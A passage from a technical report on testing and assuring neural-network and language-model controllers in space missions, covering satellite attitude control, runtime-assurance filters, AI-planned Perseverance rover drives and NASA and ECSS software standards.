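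This network was also trained by reinforcement learning, in a simulator based on textbook physics. It issued waypoints, which are directions for the satellite to turn to, and the satellite's attitude control system carried them out, whereas LeLaR commanded the wheels itself. In orbit, the network kept the sensor pointed near the mission direction until the Sun approached, then turned the sensor away from the Sun. The satellite kept to the 45-degree limit throughout the published run.

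The paper compares the network's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in a series of increasingly realistic ground tests. It includes no other controller for comparison.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it revealed here |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation, thousands of runs | Poor designs and rare combinations of conditions that defeat the network | No specific fault reported |
| Detailed simulation of this satellite | Effects of real limits, such as a wheel at full speed | No specific fault reported |
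| Flight processor connected to the simulator, ten tests | Errors in timing, message formats and the surrounding code | Commands came too often, and the waypoint calculation contained an error |
| Real control board and wheels added, eight tests | Unexpected responses from the hardware | No specific fault reported |
| Orbit | Anything the ground tests left out | Small differences in how the satellite settled after large turns |

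Both reported faults came to light when the software first ran on the flight processor. The network was issuing new directions before the satellite had settled from the previous turn, so the team made it issue commands less often. A suitable requirement, with 60 seconds only as an example, would be "The network shall not issue a new direction until the satellite has settled or 60 seconds have passed." Hobbs and colleagues don't explain the waypoint error further. It may well have been in ordinary code around the network, which would make it similar to the reversed axis on Lunar Trailblazer.

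The last ground stage was a hardware-in-the-loop test. The network sent commands to a twin of the satellite's control board, which drove real reaction wheels. A computer calculated how the satellite would have moved and sent the result back to the network. The team did not simulate broken sensors or wheels at this stage, though the paper notes that such a test bench could do so. Simulating such faults would probably have been worthwhile, given InnoCube's unresponsive wheels.

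Even if all eight hardware tests had passed with the final software, the results would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 30 percent. The thousands of simple simulations give a much tighter bound, but only for a satellite that behaves like the simple model.

The ground results closely match the flight, with attitude differences mostly below 5 degrees. The team produced the published comparison after the flight by rerunning the ground tests from the satellite's actual starting conditions, because nobody can know those conditions precisely in advance. The comparison shows that the simulators can reproduce a flight. To show that they can predict one, the team would have to publish expected limits on the pointing error beforehand and then check whether the flight stayed within them.

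### Why replayed data are not enough

Engineers often test spacecraft software by feeding it recorded data. That works for a fault detector because an alarm does not change later temperature readings, but a controller's commands change what its sensors measure next.

Suppose a satellite is 10 degrees off target, and a good controller halves the error at each step. Engineers record the errors and replay them to a new controller that overshoots, turning the satellite by 2.2 times the error at each step.

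| Step | Recorded error | New controller's turn in replay | Error if it really controls the satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | −22° | 10° |
| 2 | 5° | −11° | −12° |
| 3 | 2.5° | −5.5° | 14.4° |
| 4 | 1.25° | −2.75° | −17.3° |

In the replay, the new controller always turns the right way, and its commands shrink as the recorded error shrinks. If it controlled the satellite, it would overshoot by more each time until the satellite was swinging out of control. This doesn't show up in the replay because each new input is the result of how the good controller turned the satellite.

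Replay can still show whether the software reads its messages correctly and answers in time. To test the network's decisions, engineers need a closed loop, in which a simulator applies each command and calculates the next input from the result. The processor and hardware tests of 2026 both worked this way. A replay could easily have missed the command-timing fault they revealed, because the satellite's recorded motion stays the same however often the network issues commands.

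### Switching to a backup

Testing cannot cover every situation, so engineers may also add runtime assurance to a neural network. This is a simpler, trusted monitor that changes or overrides a controller's command when the command would break a safety limit, and it does not depend on how the controller works. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a student pilot who lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 dived until an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

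The simplest form of runtime assurance switches to a backup, which on InnoCube meant letting the satellite drift. A program called the Safety Cage would shut off the network if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second or a wheel exceeded its speed limit. Drifting was safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and can charge its battery while tumbling. That backup would not suit a craft like Lunar Trailblazer, which had to point its arrays at the Sun. The Safety Cage never triggered during the experiments, so the flights show that the network stayed within its limits, but they did not test the cage.

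*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a neural network on the International Space Station on 27 May 2025. The US Naval Research Laboratory had trained the network to control Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that uses fans to fly around inside the station. The robot completed eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. During the first attempt to dock, its position error exceeded a set threshold, and the software automatically switched from the network to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A person then ordered a second attempt, and the network docked the robot successfully.

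This test came five months before LeLaR's, so LeLaR may have been the first network to control a satellite's attitude, but it was not the first to steer a robot in space. Chapin and colleagues could not establish why the docking failed. They suspect that the robot misjudged its position because the station was moving. If so, it was fortunate that the standard controller only had to hold still after the switch. It relied on the same position estimate and might also have failed if it had tried to dock.

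The monitor must also switch early enough. Hobbs and colleagues point out in their 2021 tutorial that a car two feet from a wall has not hit it yet, but at 100 miles per hour it cannot avoid doing so. The same applies to a satellite turning towards the Sun:

stopping angle = (turn rate)² / (2 × braking rate)

A satellite turning toward the Sun at 1 degree per second, and able to slow by 0.05 degrees per second each second, needs 10 degrees to stop. At 50 degrees from the Sun, it has not yet crossed the 45-degree limit, but even if the backup brakes immediately, it will stop at 40 degrees. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup at 55 degrees or earlier.

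### Filtering a command near the 45-degree limit

Switching discards everything the network was doing. A filter changes its command only as much as safety requires. McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, write such a filter as an optimisation:

choose the u that minimises ‖u_des − u‖²

subject to ḣ(x, u) + α h(x) ≥ 0

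- u_des is the command from the network, and u is the command the satellite will carry out.
- ‖u_des − u‖² is the squared difference between the two, so the filter stays as close as possible to the network's command.
- x is the state estimate, including the satellite's attitude and rotation.
- h(x) is the safety margin, which must never become negative.
- ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which the margin would change under command u.
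- α is a positive constant that sets how quickly the margin may shrink.

For the Sun limit, the margin is:

h(x) = θ − 45°

Here θ is the angle between the sensor and the Sun. Engineers can set the limit by adding a buffer to half the sensor's field of view. McQuinn and colleagues use a 60-degree field of view and a 10-degree buffer, which gives a limit of 40 degrees. A 15-degree buffer would give the 45-degree limit of the 2026 flight.

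To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the filter can set the satellite's turn rate directly. Let u be positive when the sensor turns away from the Sun, and let the Sun approach at 0.06 degrees per second, about its fastest apparent motion in McQuinn and colleagues' orbit. The margin then changes at u − 0.06. With α set to 0.02 per second, the safety condition becomes:

u ≥ 0.06 − 0.02 × (θ − 45)

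The network keeps commanding −0.5 degrees per second, towards the Sun, because the mission direction lies that way.

| Angle to the Sun | Lowest safe turn rate | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | −0.84°/s | −0.50°/s, unchanged |
| 60° | −0.24°/s | −0.24°/s |
| 50° | −0.04°/s | −0.04°/s |
| 48° | 0°/s | 0°/s |
| 45° | +0.06°/s | +0.06°/s |

The filter does nothing while the sensor points far from the Sun. As the sensor points closer to the Sun, the filter slows the turn, and at the 45-degree limit it turns the sensor away exactly as fast as the Sun approaches. Under these assumptions, the angle between the sensor and the Sun never falls below 45 degrees, however bad the network's commands are.

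Real wheels set the satellite's acceleration and not its turn rate, so the filter has to look further ahead. McQuinn and colleagues apply the same kind of condition twice, first to the margin and then to the result. For the Sun limit, with a constant α for the first and β for the second, this gives:

θ̈ + (α + β) θ̇ + αβ (θ − 45) ≥ 0

One dot means the angle's rate of change and two dots mean its acceleration. If the angle is shrinking quickly, θ̇ is strongly negative, and the filter has to command an acceleration away from the Sun to satisfy the condition. The filter therefore starts braking before the satellite reaches the limit.

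A satellite has other limits, and they can conflict. Turning away from the Sun may leave the battery uncharged or point the antenna away from Earth. McQuinn and colleagues let the filter break the antenna limit when it could not otherwise find a solution, but the optimisation penalised this heavily. They then simulated 5,000 flights from random safe starting conditions, with no main controller active. The satellite stayed within all its other limits in 98.32 percent of them. About half of the 84 failures involved the Sun limit. When the optimisation failed, their simulation passed on the original command unchanged. In orbit, switching to a simple backup would be safer.

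These simulations also assumed perfect knowledge of the satellite's attitude. If the estimate is 20 degrees wrong, the filter may calculate an angle of 50 degrees when the true angle is 30. A larger buffer covers small errors, but detecting an error as large as Schiaparelli's 165 degrees requires independent evidence. A requirement could read, "If a light sensor mounted beside the instrument detects the Sun within 45 degrees, the satellite shall close the instrument's cover, whatever the attitude estimate shows."

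Faults make the estimate harder to check, because the software needs a good estimate to identify a broken part, but must know which parts work to calculate one. Caltech's *A New Approach to Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes s-FEAST, an algorithm that addresses both problems together. When the data look wrong, the craft makes small test movements chosen to reveal the fault without risking a collision. The algorithm has worked on a model spacecraft that glides on a cushion of air and on a ground vehicle.

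The 2026 flight adds little evidence about filters. Hobbs and colleagues leave the performance of their guardrails (their term for runtime assurance) to a later paper. They explain that a filter like the one above needs access to low-level commands. If a network only issues waypoints, engineers must instead switch to a backup or adjust the instructions the network receives, and both methods tend to intervene earlier than necessary.

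### A warning at 900 seconds

The 2026 team also built BetterNet, a monitor meant to warn of poor network performance earlier than a guardrail, which acts when a limit is near. During simulated flights on the ground, they recorded the numbers that the network calculates internally as it produces each answer. They fitted a statistical model linking these numbers to the chance of meeting both the pointing requirement and the Sun limit, then applied it to data from the flight. BetterNet also produced an outlier score, which rises if the network's internal numbers are unlike those in the simulations.

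The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds. The satellite stopped meeting the 30-degree pointing requirement nearly six minutes later, at about 1,250 seconds. The outlier score stayed low, so the monitor treated the situation as familiar.

The network probably behaved correctly. If the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the mission direction, no controller can keep the sensor both within 30 degrees of that direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The network met the Sun limit instead of the pointing requirement, which was the right priority.

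This also suggests that a simpler rule, which tracked the growing angle between the sensor and the mission direction, could have given the same warning. If the Sun moved straight towards the mission direction at 0.06 degrees per second, and the satellite missed its requirement when the Sun was 15 degrees from that direction, the Sun was about 36 degrees from it at 900 seconds. The sensor would already have had to lean 9 degrees away from the mission direction to respect the Sun limit. Engineers can also calculate the Sun's path long before the flight. The monitor would be more valuable if it detected problems that such calculations miss, but this case did not test that.

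One correct warning shows that a model fitted to simulations can produce a useful signal from flight data, but not how often the monitor would miss a failure or raise a false alarm. The published result is also a curve that begins to fall, so somebody has to choose the level that triggers an alarm. Setting that level low to avoid false alarms would shorten the six minutes of warning. A better test would fix the level in advance and run the monitor through many flights, including some where performance dips briefly and then recovers. The requirement could be "The monitor shall warn at least two minutes before 95 percent of missed pointing requirements, with no more than one false warning in 100 hours."

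The monitor also depends on the same state estimate as the network. Suppose a gyroscope fault makes the estimate 20 degrees wrong. The network's inputs and internal numbers would look ordinary, and the monitor would predict good performance while the sensor pointed in the wrong direction. The outlier score might not help, because a wrong attitude estimate can look just like a familiar one. Engineers could check this in a hardware-in-the-loop test by shifting the attitude estimate but not the simulator's true attitude, and seeing whether the monitor or the guardrail reacts.

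### How far proof can go

Formal verification aims to prove how a network behaves for every input in a range, which no number of tests can do. One method calculates the lowest and highest values each unit in the network could produce. Suppose a unit calculates 2a − b and replaces negative results with zero. If a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1, its output is between 1 and 4. The software repeats this calculation through the network until it has limits on the final command.

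These limits are safe but often too wide. For example, if two units always output the same value, their difference is zero, but software that tracks only each unit's range, say 1 to 2, will calculate that the difference could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges gives tighter limits, but dividing each of LeLaR's 39 inputs into ten ranges would produce 10³⁹ combinations. More advanced methods avoid much but not all of this work.

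A proof is also harder when it covers a longer period. To prove that a satellite never turns towards the Sun, the software has to calculate every attitude the first command could lead to, then every command that could follow, and so on. If the excess width grows by 5 percent at each step, it is 19 times larger after 60 steps, and a 15-minute LeLaR experiment with one command a second has 900 steps.

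Hobbs and colleagues conclude in the 2026 paper that formal methods for neural networks still work only for small sets of states and short periods, and are therefore impractical for complex spacecraft control. LeLaR's network is tiny by modern standards, with roughly 11,000 adjustable numbers, but Djebko and colleagues also list formal verification as future work.

For now, verifying the guardrail is more practical than verifying the network. The 2021 tutorial argues that this is usually easier because a guardrail only has to keep the craft safe, not complete the mission. Engineers also don't have to verify the guardrail again each time they retrain the network. But the tutorial warns that the guarantee fails if the real craft differs significantly from the model it is based on, and that engineers still need some confidence in the network itself. A satellite whose guardrail constantly overrides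 its network may stay safe without accomplishing anything.

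## Language models in mission planning: the Perseverance drives of December 2025

Runtime assurance suits a controller like LeLaR's because simple software can check a torque or turn rate against a limit. A language model can write a whole plan, and the worst fault in a plan may be an omission. In December 2025, JPL used Anthropic's language model Claude to propose routes for Perseverance, the rover that had carried Ingenuity to Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world. Claude worked on Earth, people reviewed its routes, and the rover steered itself around obstacles.

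### From orbital pictures to rover commands

Because of the radio delay, the rover's drivers normally study the terrain in advance and mark a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. For the two drives, Claude did most of this work, using pictures from HiRISE, a camera on a NASA Mars orbiter, and slope data from elevation maps. According to JPL, it identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then generated a continuous path with waypoints.

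Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives more detail about the process. The company sells Claude and benefits if the drives look impressive, so its favourable judgements carry less weight than its description of the steps:

1. JPL engineers gathered data and experience from years of driving the rover and supplied them to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.
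2. Claude analysed the overhead pictures and joined ten-metre segments into a path.
3. It criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints.
4. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from an earlier Mars rover mission.
5. The engineers ran the commands through a simulation, reviewed the route and made changes.

The third step can remove careless errors, but it cannot reveal a hazard that is missing from the model's input. The drivers found a case of this where the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Pictures from the rover's own cameras showed the ripples more clearly than orbital images did, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. Anthropic calls the changes minor and says that Claude had not seen the ground-level pictures.

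JPL, however, says the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. Anthropic's version is more convincing on this point because it explains why the drivers changed the corridor. It also fits NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, which shows that the drivers set the first part of the 10 December route themselves, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead.

Without the drivers' review, the mission would have had ground-level pictures that the planner lacked. A requirement could prevent this: "The planning input shall contain every picture the drivers would consult for the same route, or a list of those left out." A program could test this requirement by comparing the planner's files with the drivers' files.

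### What the simulated rover and the real one could catch

Before sending the commands, JPL ran them through a "digital twin", a software replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says it did this to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

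The half a million variables measure how much of the rover the simulation covers, not how much of Mars. Each HiRISE pixel covers roughly 25 to 30 centimetres of ground, so a rock 40 centimetres across is about one and a half pixels wide. If the rock is missing from the simulated terrain, the simulated rover can drive straight through the rock's location while every variable stays normal.

On Mars, the rover's self-driving software, AutoNav, provides another check by steering around obstacles between waypoints, though it cannot plan far ahead. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reconstructs the second drive and shows the rover building a height map of the ground and comparing several possible paths as it moved. The drive took two and a half hours, at an average of 1.6 metres a minute. AutoNav could choose paths only inside "keep-in zones", areas marked on the map in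 advance. Because AutoNav chose the path between waypoints, NASA's map of the drive shows one line for the path through Claude's waypoints and another for the path the rover took.

The next table is a judgement of what each check would probably catch, based on how it works.

| Problem | Simulated rover | AutoNav |
|---|---|---|
| Command the flight software cannot read | Catches it | No help |
| Waypoint on a steep slope that the elevation map shows | Catches it | Probably avoids the slope |
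| Rock too small to show in the orbital pictures | Misses it | Probably steers around it |
| Soft sand that looks like firm ground | Misses it | May miss it, because a height map shows shape and not firmness |
| Written warning that the model overlooked | Misses it, unless the simulator has the same rule | Misses it, unless the rover can sense the danger |

Soft sand is a serious danger. The Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. A rover can detect this danger from its slip, the share of its wheel motion that does not move it forward:

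slip = 1 − distance travelled / distance the wheels rolled

If the wheels roll 2 metres and the rover advances 0.8 metres, the slip is 60 percent. A rule that stops the rover above a chosen slip would work without a warning from the planner, but only after the wheels are in the sand.

### What two drives can show

The drives show that a language model can turn orbital pictures into commands that a real rover can follow, with people and conventional software checking the work. As evidence of reliability, two successes are worth very little. With so few runs, the calculation used for Remote Agent needs its exact form:

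(1 − p)² = 0.05

p = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 78%

The record is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 78 percent per drive. Counting ten-metre segments instead of drives gives a lower figure, but the evidence is no stronger. The rover covered 456 metres, or about 46 segments, which gives an upper bound of about 6 percent per segment. At that failure rate, a 250-metre drive of 25 segments would succeed only about one time in five.

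Claude shares credit for the successes with the drivers, who planned part of the second route and corrected the corridor, and with AutoNav, which chose the exact path. To judge Claude's contribution, an outsider would need to know how many waypoints the drivers moved and how often AutoNav had to avoid something on the planned line. Neither JPL's account nor Anthropic's gives these figures. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers expect the method to halve planning time, but that estimate does not measure accuracy. In a fairer comparison, drivers and the model would separately plan the same past drives, and other drivers would judge the routes without knowing which were the model's.

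Simulation allows far more trials. Ku, Tevere and colleagues (2026), in *OWLS*, tested a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, on simulated Mars and Moon rovers over 200 computer-generated terrains. They also tested it on a physical rover, indoors and off-road. The model receives one camera picture and a description of ground that is safe to drive on. It scores every pixel, and the software projects the scores onto the ground as permitted speeds. A conventional planner then looks for the quickest path:

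travel time = sum of (length of each stretch / speed allowed there)

Suppose the direct path crosses 10 metres of sand, where the allowed speed is 0.01 metres per second, and a 15-metre detour crosses bedrock, where it is 0.04. The direct path takes 1,000 seconds and the detour takes 375, so the planner selects the detour. If the model misclassifies the sand as bedrock, the planner correctly calculates 250 seconds for the direct path from the wrong speed and sends the rover into the sand.

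This design needs no task-specific training and no sensor other than the camera, so it is easy to use on a new rover. It also removes a chance to catch errors, because there is no second sensor to check the images against. If all 200 simulated runs had succeeded, they would support a failure rate of at most 1.5 percent, but only on terrain like the simulator's. Ku and colleagues assume that similar-looking ground has similar physical properties, which is usually reasonable but fails where a thin crust covers loose sand.

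### How a language model can mishandle a planning package

A planning package for a long drive might contain dozens of pictures and many pages of rules and warnings. Studies of ordinary text and pictures show how a language model can make mistakes with such material. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer, so the studies' error rates should not be applied to the Perseverance drives.

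A model can overlook a fact in a long input, particularly if the fact and the task use different words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tested models on single facts hidden in long texts. For example, a text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model would be asked which character has been to Dresden. When the text was 32,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), 11 of the 13 models scored less than half as well as they had on short texts. Similarly, a rover's planning package might mention that the wheels sank in pale ripples last week. The model would have to connect this with a pale patch on today's route, even if no rule declares the patch unsafe.

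Models also invent details. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for one researcher's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that training and testing reward guessing, because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty. In a drive plan, a model could similarly report a slope of 8 degrees where the elevation map has no data. Ordinary software can catch this if the requirement is "Every measurement in the plan shall name the map or picture it comes from, and a program shall confirm that the source contains that value."

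Misread pictures are harder to catch this way, since a picture contains no list of correct values. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to a three-stripe logo. The models tended to give the usual number, relying on the familiar version instead of the image shown, and averaged about 17 percent accuracy on the counting questions. A route planner with the same weakness might label a smooth, pale patch of sand as bedrock because most such patches in its examples were bedrock.

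Finally, instructions can contradict each other. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *IHEval*, in which some instructions have priority over others. All the models they tested did much worse when the instructions conflicted, and the best open-source model resolved only 48 percent of the conflicts correctly. Suppose Monday's notice closes a slope to the rover and Wednesday's notice reopens it, but only for another kind of drive. A plan that follows Wednesday's notice without mentioning Monday's looks complete, so a reviewer has no reason to look for the earlier notice. The requirement should therefore cover how the planner chooses and what it reports: "If two notices conflict, the planner shall follow the one with higher authority and tell the drivers about the conflict. If neither has higher authority, it shall follow the more restrictive one."

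### Planting hazards in the input

Engineers can measure these errors by planting hazards whose correct handling they already know. They would start with packages from past drives, each containing the pictures, elevation map and notices for one drive, and follow these steps:

1. Run the planner on the unaltered package and record the route.
2. Plant one item that should change this route. It could be a boulder field drawn across the path in both the picture and the elevation map, a notice that closes a slope the path climbs, or two contradictory notices about that slope.
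3. Run the planner again and check the new route.
4. Give any plan that missed the item to the simulated rover and to drivers who do not know about it, and record whether they catch the error.

The first step keeps a planner from passing by luck, since most routes would miss a boulder field that engineers planted in a random place. A plan should count as reflecting the item only if the route changes correctly, so a plan that mentions the boulders and then crosses them fails. For contradictory notices, the planner must also report the conflict.

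Engineers should vary both the position and the wording of written notices. A notice can come at the start, middle or end of the package. It can use the same terms as the driving rules ("no driving on slopes above 15 degrees in zone C"), use other terms ("keep off the steep ground in zone C") or only imply the danger ("the wheels slipped badly yesterday where zone C rises"). That makes nine combinations. For pictures, engineers can vary the size and contrast of the hazard. They should also edit some pictures without adding a hazard, to check that the model is responding to boulders and not to traces of editing.

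Suppose the developer claims that the planner reflects at least 99 percent of planted items. If the test allows no misses, the calculation used for Remote Agent gives the number of items needed for 95 percent confidence:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The planner must therefore reflect all 299 items. Even a planner with a true rate of 99.5 percent would fail this test more than three times in four. A larger test can allow a few misses and still support the same claim.

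| Planted items | Misses allowed | Chance that a 99.5% planner passes | Chance that a 99.9% planner passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 97% |

These figures assume independent items. Moving one notice to 299 places in a single package would mostly retest the same package, so the items should come from many different drives. A language model can also give different answers to the same input, so engineers could run each package five times and count the item as reflected only if all five plans handle it correctly.

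A high overall rate can hide a weakness in one of the nine combinations. If the combinations are equally common, a planner that misses 9 percent of the notices that sit in the middle of the package and only imply a danger, but reflects all the others, still reflects 99 percent overall. To support a separate 99 percent claim for each combination, the engineers would need 9 × 299, or 2,691, items. As a compromise, they could use 628 items and fail the planner if both permitted misses fall in the same combination.

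The pass level also has to limit excessive caution, as the requirement for a pose network does. The full requirement might be: "The planner shall reflect at least 626 of 628 planted items, with no more than one miss in any combination of position and wording. On at least 95 percent of unaltered packages, it shall produce a safe route no more than 20 percent longer than the drivers' own."

Even 99 percent may be too low for a planner working without review. If a typical drive depends on five such items, the planner will mishandle at least one of them in about one drive out of 20 (1 − 0.99⁵). The fourth step matters because drivers would catch some of these errors. If they caught nine out of ten, about one drive in 200 would go ahead with an error. They might catch fewer as they came to trust the planner, especially if managers used the time saved to schedule more drives.

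### Solo: observing first, then flying alone

AstroForge, an American company that hopes to mine asteroids, plans to remove people from the process entirely. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reports that the company has announced an autonomy system called Solo. Solo will first fly in "shadow mode" on a spacecraft called DeepSpace-2, where it will observe and propose decisions while people remain in control. A later craft, Autonomy-1, is meant to complete its mission after separation from the rocket "without a single command from the ground".

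The company lost its previous spacecraft, Odin, which had launched on the same rocket as Athena and Lunar Trailblazer. Gialich (2025), in *Spacecraft Test and Integration*, describes how the company then stopped treating testing as the last phase of a project and made "testability" a design requirement. For DeepSpace-2, this meant simpler integration and earlier verification. These changes should help the spacecraft as a whole, but they are not evidence about Solo's decisions.

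Shadow mode is a sensible first step, and JPL could use it with Claude by comparing Claude's routes with the drivers' before using any of them. Shadow mode exposes the software to real noise, delays and missing data without risk to the craft, provided the software's outputs cannot reach the controls. It can also show whether the software runs properly on the flight computer. AstroForge lists an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier Industrial for DeepSpace-2, a compact computer that is almost certainly too small to run a model like Claude.

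But shadow mode has the same weakness as replaying recorded data to a controller, because Solo's inputs will always result from the operators' decisions instead of its own. Suppose operators make 500 decisions and Solo proposes the same one in 490 cases. The engineers can study the ten disagreements, and Solo may have been right in some of them. If all ten were mistakes, Solo would have about a 1 in 24,000 chance of completing a 500-decision mission without an error at the same rate (0.98⁵⁰⁰). If it made the right decision 99.9 percent of the time, the chance would be 61 percent. A craft can survive many mistakes, but shadow mode can't show whether Solo could have recovered from its own, because the craft follows the operators' commands.

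A quiet flight would also give Solo few emergencies to respond to. Engineers could fill both gaps with closed-loop ground tests that inject faults like those on Lunar Trailblazer. They could also include contradictory data, such as a healthy battery voltage with no current from the solar arrays, and apply the same pass level as for a route planner.

The engineers may have little time to learn from the observation flight. DeepSpace-2 is due to launch with IM-3, the next lunar mission from Intuitive Machines, the company that built Athena. AstroForge's site gave the launch date as late 2026, but Zacks' *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* and Asianet Newsable's *LUNR CEO Highlights ‘Record’ Q3* both report a target of March or April 2027 for IM-3. DeepSpace-2 will presumably be delayed too. If Autonomy-1 still launches in 2027, the engineers will have at most about nine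 months between the two launches to collect Solo's decisions, investigate the disagreements, correct the software and test it again.

Distance alone does not require Autonomy-1 to fly without help. AstroForge says DeepSpace-2's radio has a range of up to 20 million km, at which a signal takes about 67 seconds each way. If Autonomy-1 has a similar radio, operators could often correct a slow problem such as a draining battery. But they would have a reason to wait, because a single command would invalidate the claim that the craft had flown alone. AstroForge could remove this pressure by setting the conditions for intervention before launch, with a rule such as "If the battery falls below 40 percent and is still falling after 30 minutes, the operators shall take control."

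## What NASA and European standards demand of developers

NASA and European software standards bind a private company only through a contract, so AstroForge can decide for itself when people should take over Autonomy-1. Where the standards apply, they require tests traceable to written requirements and, for the most critical software, reviewers independent of the developer. But they were written for conventional code, and one of their main measures of how thoroughly software has been tested reveals almost nothing about a trained network.

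### Which texts bind, and on whom

NASA's main directive on software engineering is NPR 7150.2. The current edition, 7150.2D, took effect on 8 March 2022 and is set to expire five years later (NASA, 2022). It binds NASA's own centres, but JPL, which Caltech runs under contract, and outside companies must follow it only as far as their agreements with NASA specify. The same terms apply to NASA-STD-8739.8B, the standard on software assurance, the work of checking that developers follow a sound process and that the result is safe.

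NASA also publishes a non-binding handbook, NASA-HDBK-2203, which it describes as practical guidance for meeting both texts. According to NASA (2026), the handbook now lists objective evidence for each requirement, so a developer can see what a reviewer is likely to ask for.

In Europe, ESA, national agencies and companies write joint standards through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). ECSS-E-ST-40C covers software engineering, and ECSS-Q-ST-80C covers software product assurance, roughly the counterpart of NASA's assurance standard. ECSS revised both in April 2025. The standards are not law, but they become binding when a customer, often ESA, names them in a contract. The customer can drop or change individual requirements to suit the project, and the main contractor then passes the requirements on to its suppliers. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) contains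 only guidelines.

When NASA orders a spacecraft, it can therefore prescribe how the builder develops the software, but when it pays a company such as Intuitive Machines to carry instruments to the Moon, it generally lets the company decide. The company can still follow the standards voluntarily, and a court might use them to judge whether it took reasonable care.

### Classifying a hazard detector

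Suppose a lander photographs the ground from 500 metres up. An onboard network marks rocks taller than 30 centimetres and slopes steeper than 10 degrees, and conventional software steers the lander to an unmarked spot.

NASA sorts software into six classes, from A for crewed spacecraft and B for the main functions of uncrewed ones down to F for office systems. The detector would be in Class B, or Class A with people on board. (These letters are separate from the mission risk classes, under which Lunar Trailblazer is Class D.) NASA (2024) counts 100 requirements in the directive, and the software's class determines which apply.

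The project must also decide whether the software is critical. Under the assurance standard, software is safety-critical if, for example, it can contribute to a hazard or is supposed to detect or control one. A detector on a crewed lander is clearly safety-critical. On an uncrewed lander it is mission-critical, but it is also safety-critical only if the project's hazard analysis counts the loss of the lander as a hazard.

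ECSS starts from the worst consequence of a failure and then considers whether something else would prevent that consequence.

| Worst consequence | Software category with no other safeguard | Category with an approved safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life | A | B |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major, such as serious damage to the mission's results | C | D |
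| Minor | D | D |

The detector on an uncrewed lander would normally be in category B. If a laser scanner with its own conventional software could also keep the lander off dangerous ground, the detector could drop to category C, but the scanner's software would then have to meet the rules for category B.

### Twelve rules for critical software

NASA's *Safety-Critical Software Design Requirements* sets out SWE-134, a rule for both safety-critical and mission-critical software. The table summarizes six of its twelve parts and shows how they apply to the detector.

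| Rule | For the hazard detector |
|---|---|
| Start and restart in a known safe state | After a restart, treat all ground as unchecked until a new picture arrives |
| Reject commands that are dangerous out of sequence | Ignore an order to choose a site before the hazard map is ready |
| Detect unintended changes to memory and recover | Compare the network's stored numbers with a checksum, because radiation can alter them |
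| Check inputs and outputs | Reject a picture with the wrong time stamp or a map with missing areas |
| Let no single software event start an identified hazard | Require a second source of evidence before approving a site |
| Respond in time to prevent the hazard | Deliver the map while the lander can still change course |

The fourth rule describes a check that Ingenuity's software lacked. The first rule is harder to satisfy than it looks, because a known state can still be unsafe, as Lunar Trailblazer's safe mode was.

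Engineers could meet all twelve rules with ordinary code around the network, because none of the rules requires the network to recognise a rock. The project has to set that requirement itself, for example "The detector shall mark at least 99 percent of rocks taller than 30 centimetres." NASA's directive requires developers to trace each requirement to the design, the code and a test. But a network has no line of code that measures a rock's height, and AIAA warns that tracing requirements into an AI model may be impossible.

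Inspection has the same limitation. NASA instructs assurance staff to assess the source code against SWE-134 at each code inspection. It also requires reviewers to use a checklist or a formal reading technique and to track every action until it is resolved. This would work well for finding a wrong time stamp in the software that feeds pictures to the network, but reading the network's parameters would not show which boulders it misses.

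### Who checks the checkers

NASA's directive requires independent verification and validation (IV&V) for its largest projects, crewed projects, medium-sized projects with a low tolerance for risk, and any others that headquarters selects. A low-cost mission like Lunar Trailblazer is exempt by default. To be independent, the reviewers must choose their own methods, report to different managers than the developer does, and have a budget the developer does not control.

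ECSS normally requires a third party to verify software in categories A and B. If the risk does not justify the cost, the customer can accept a separate team within the developer's company.

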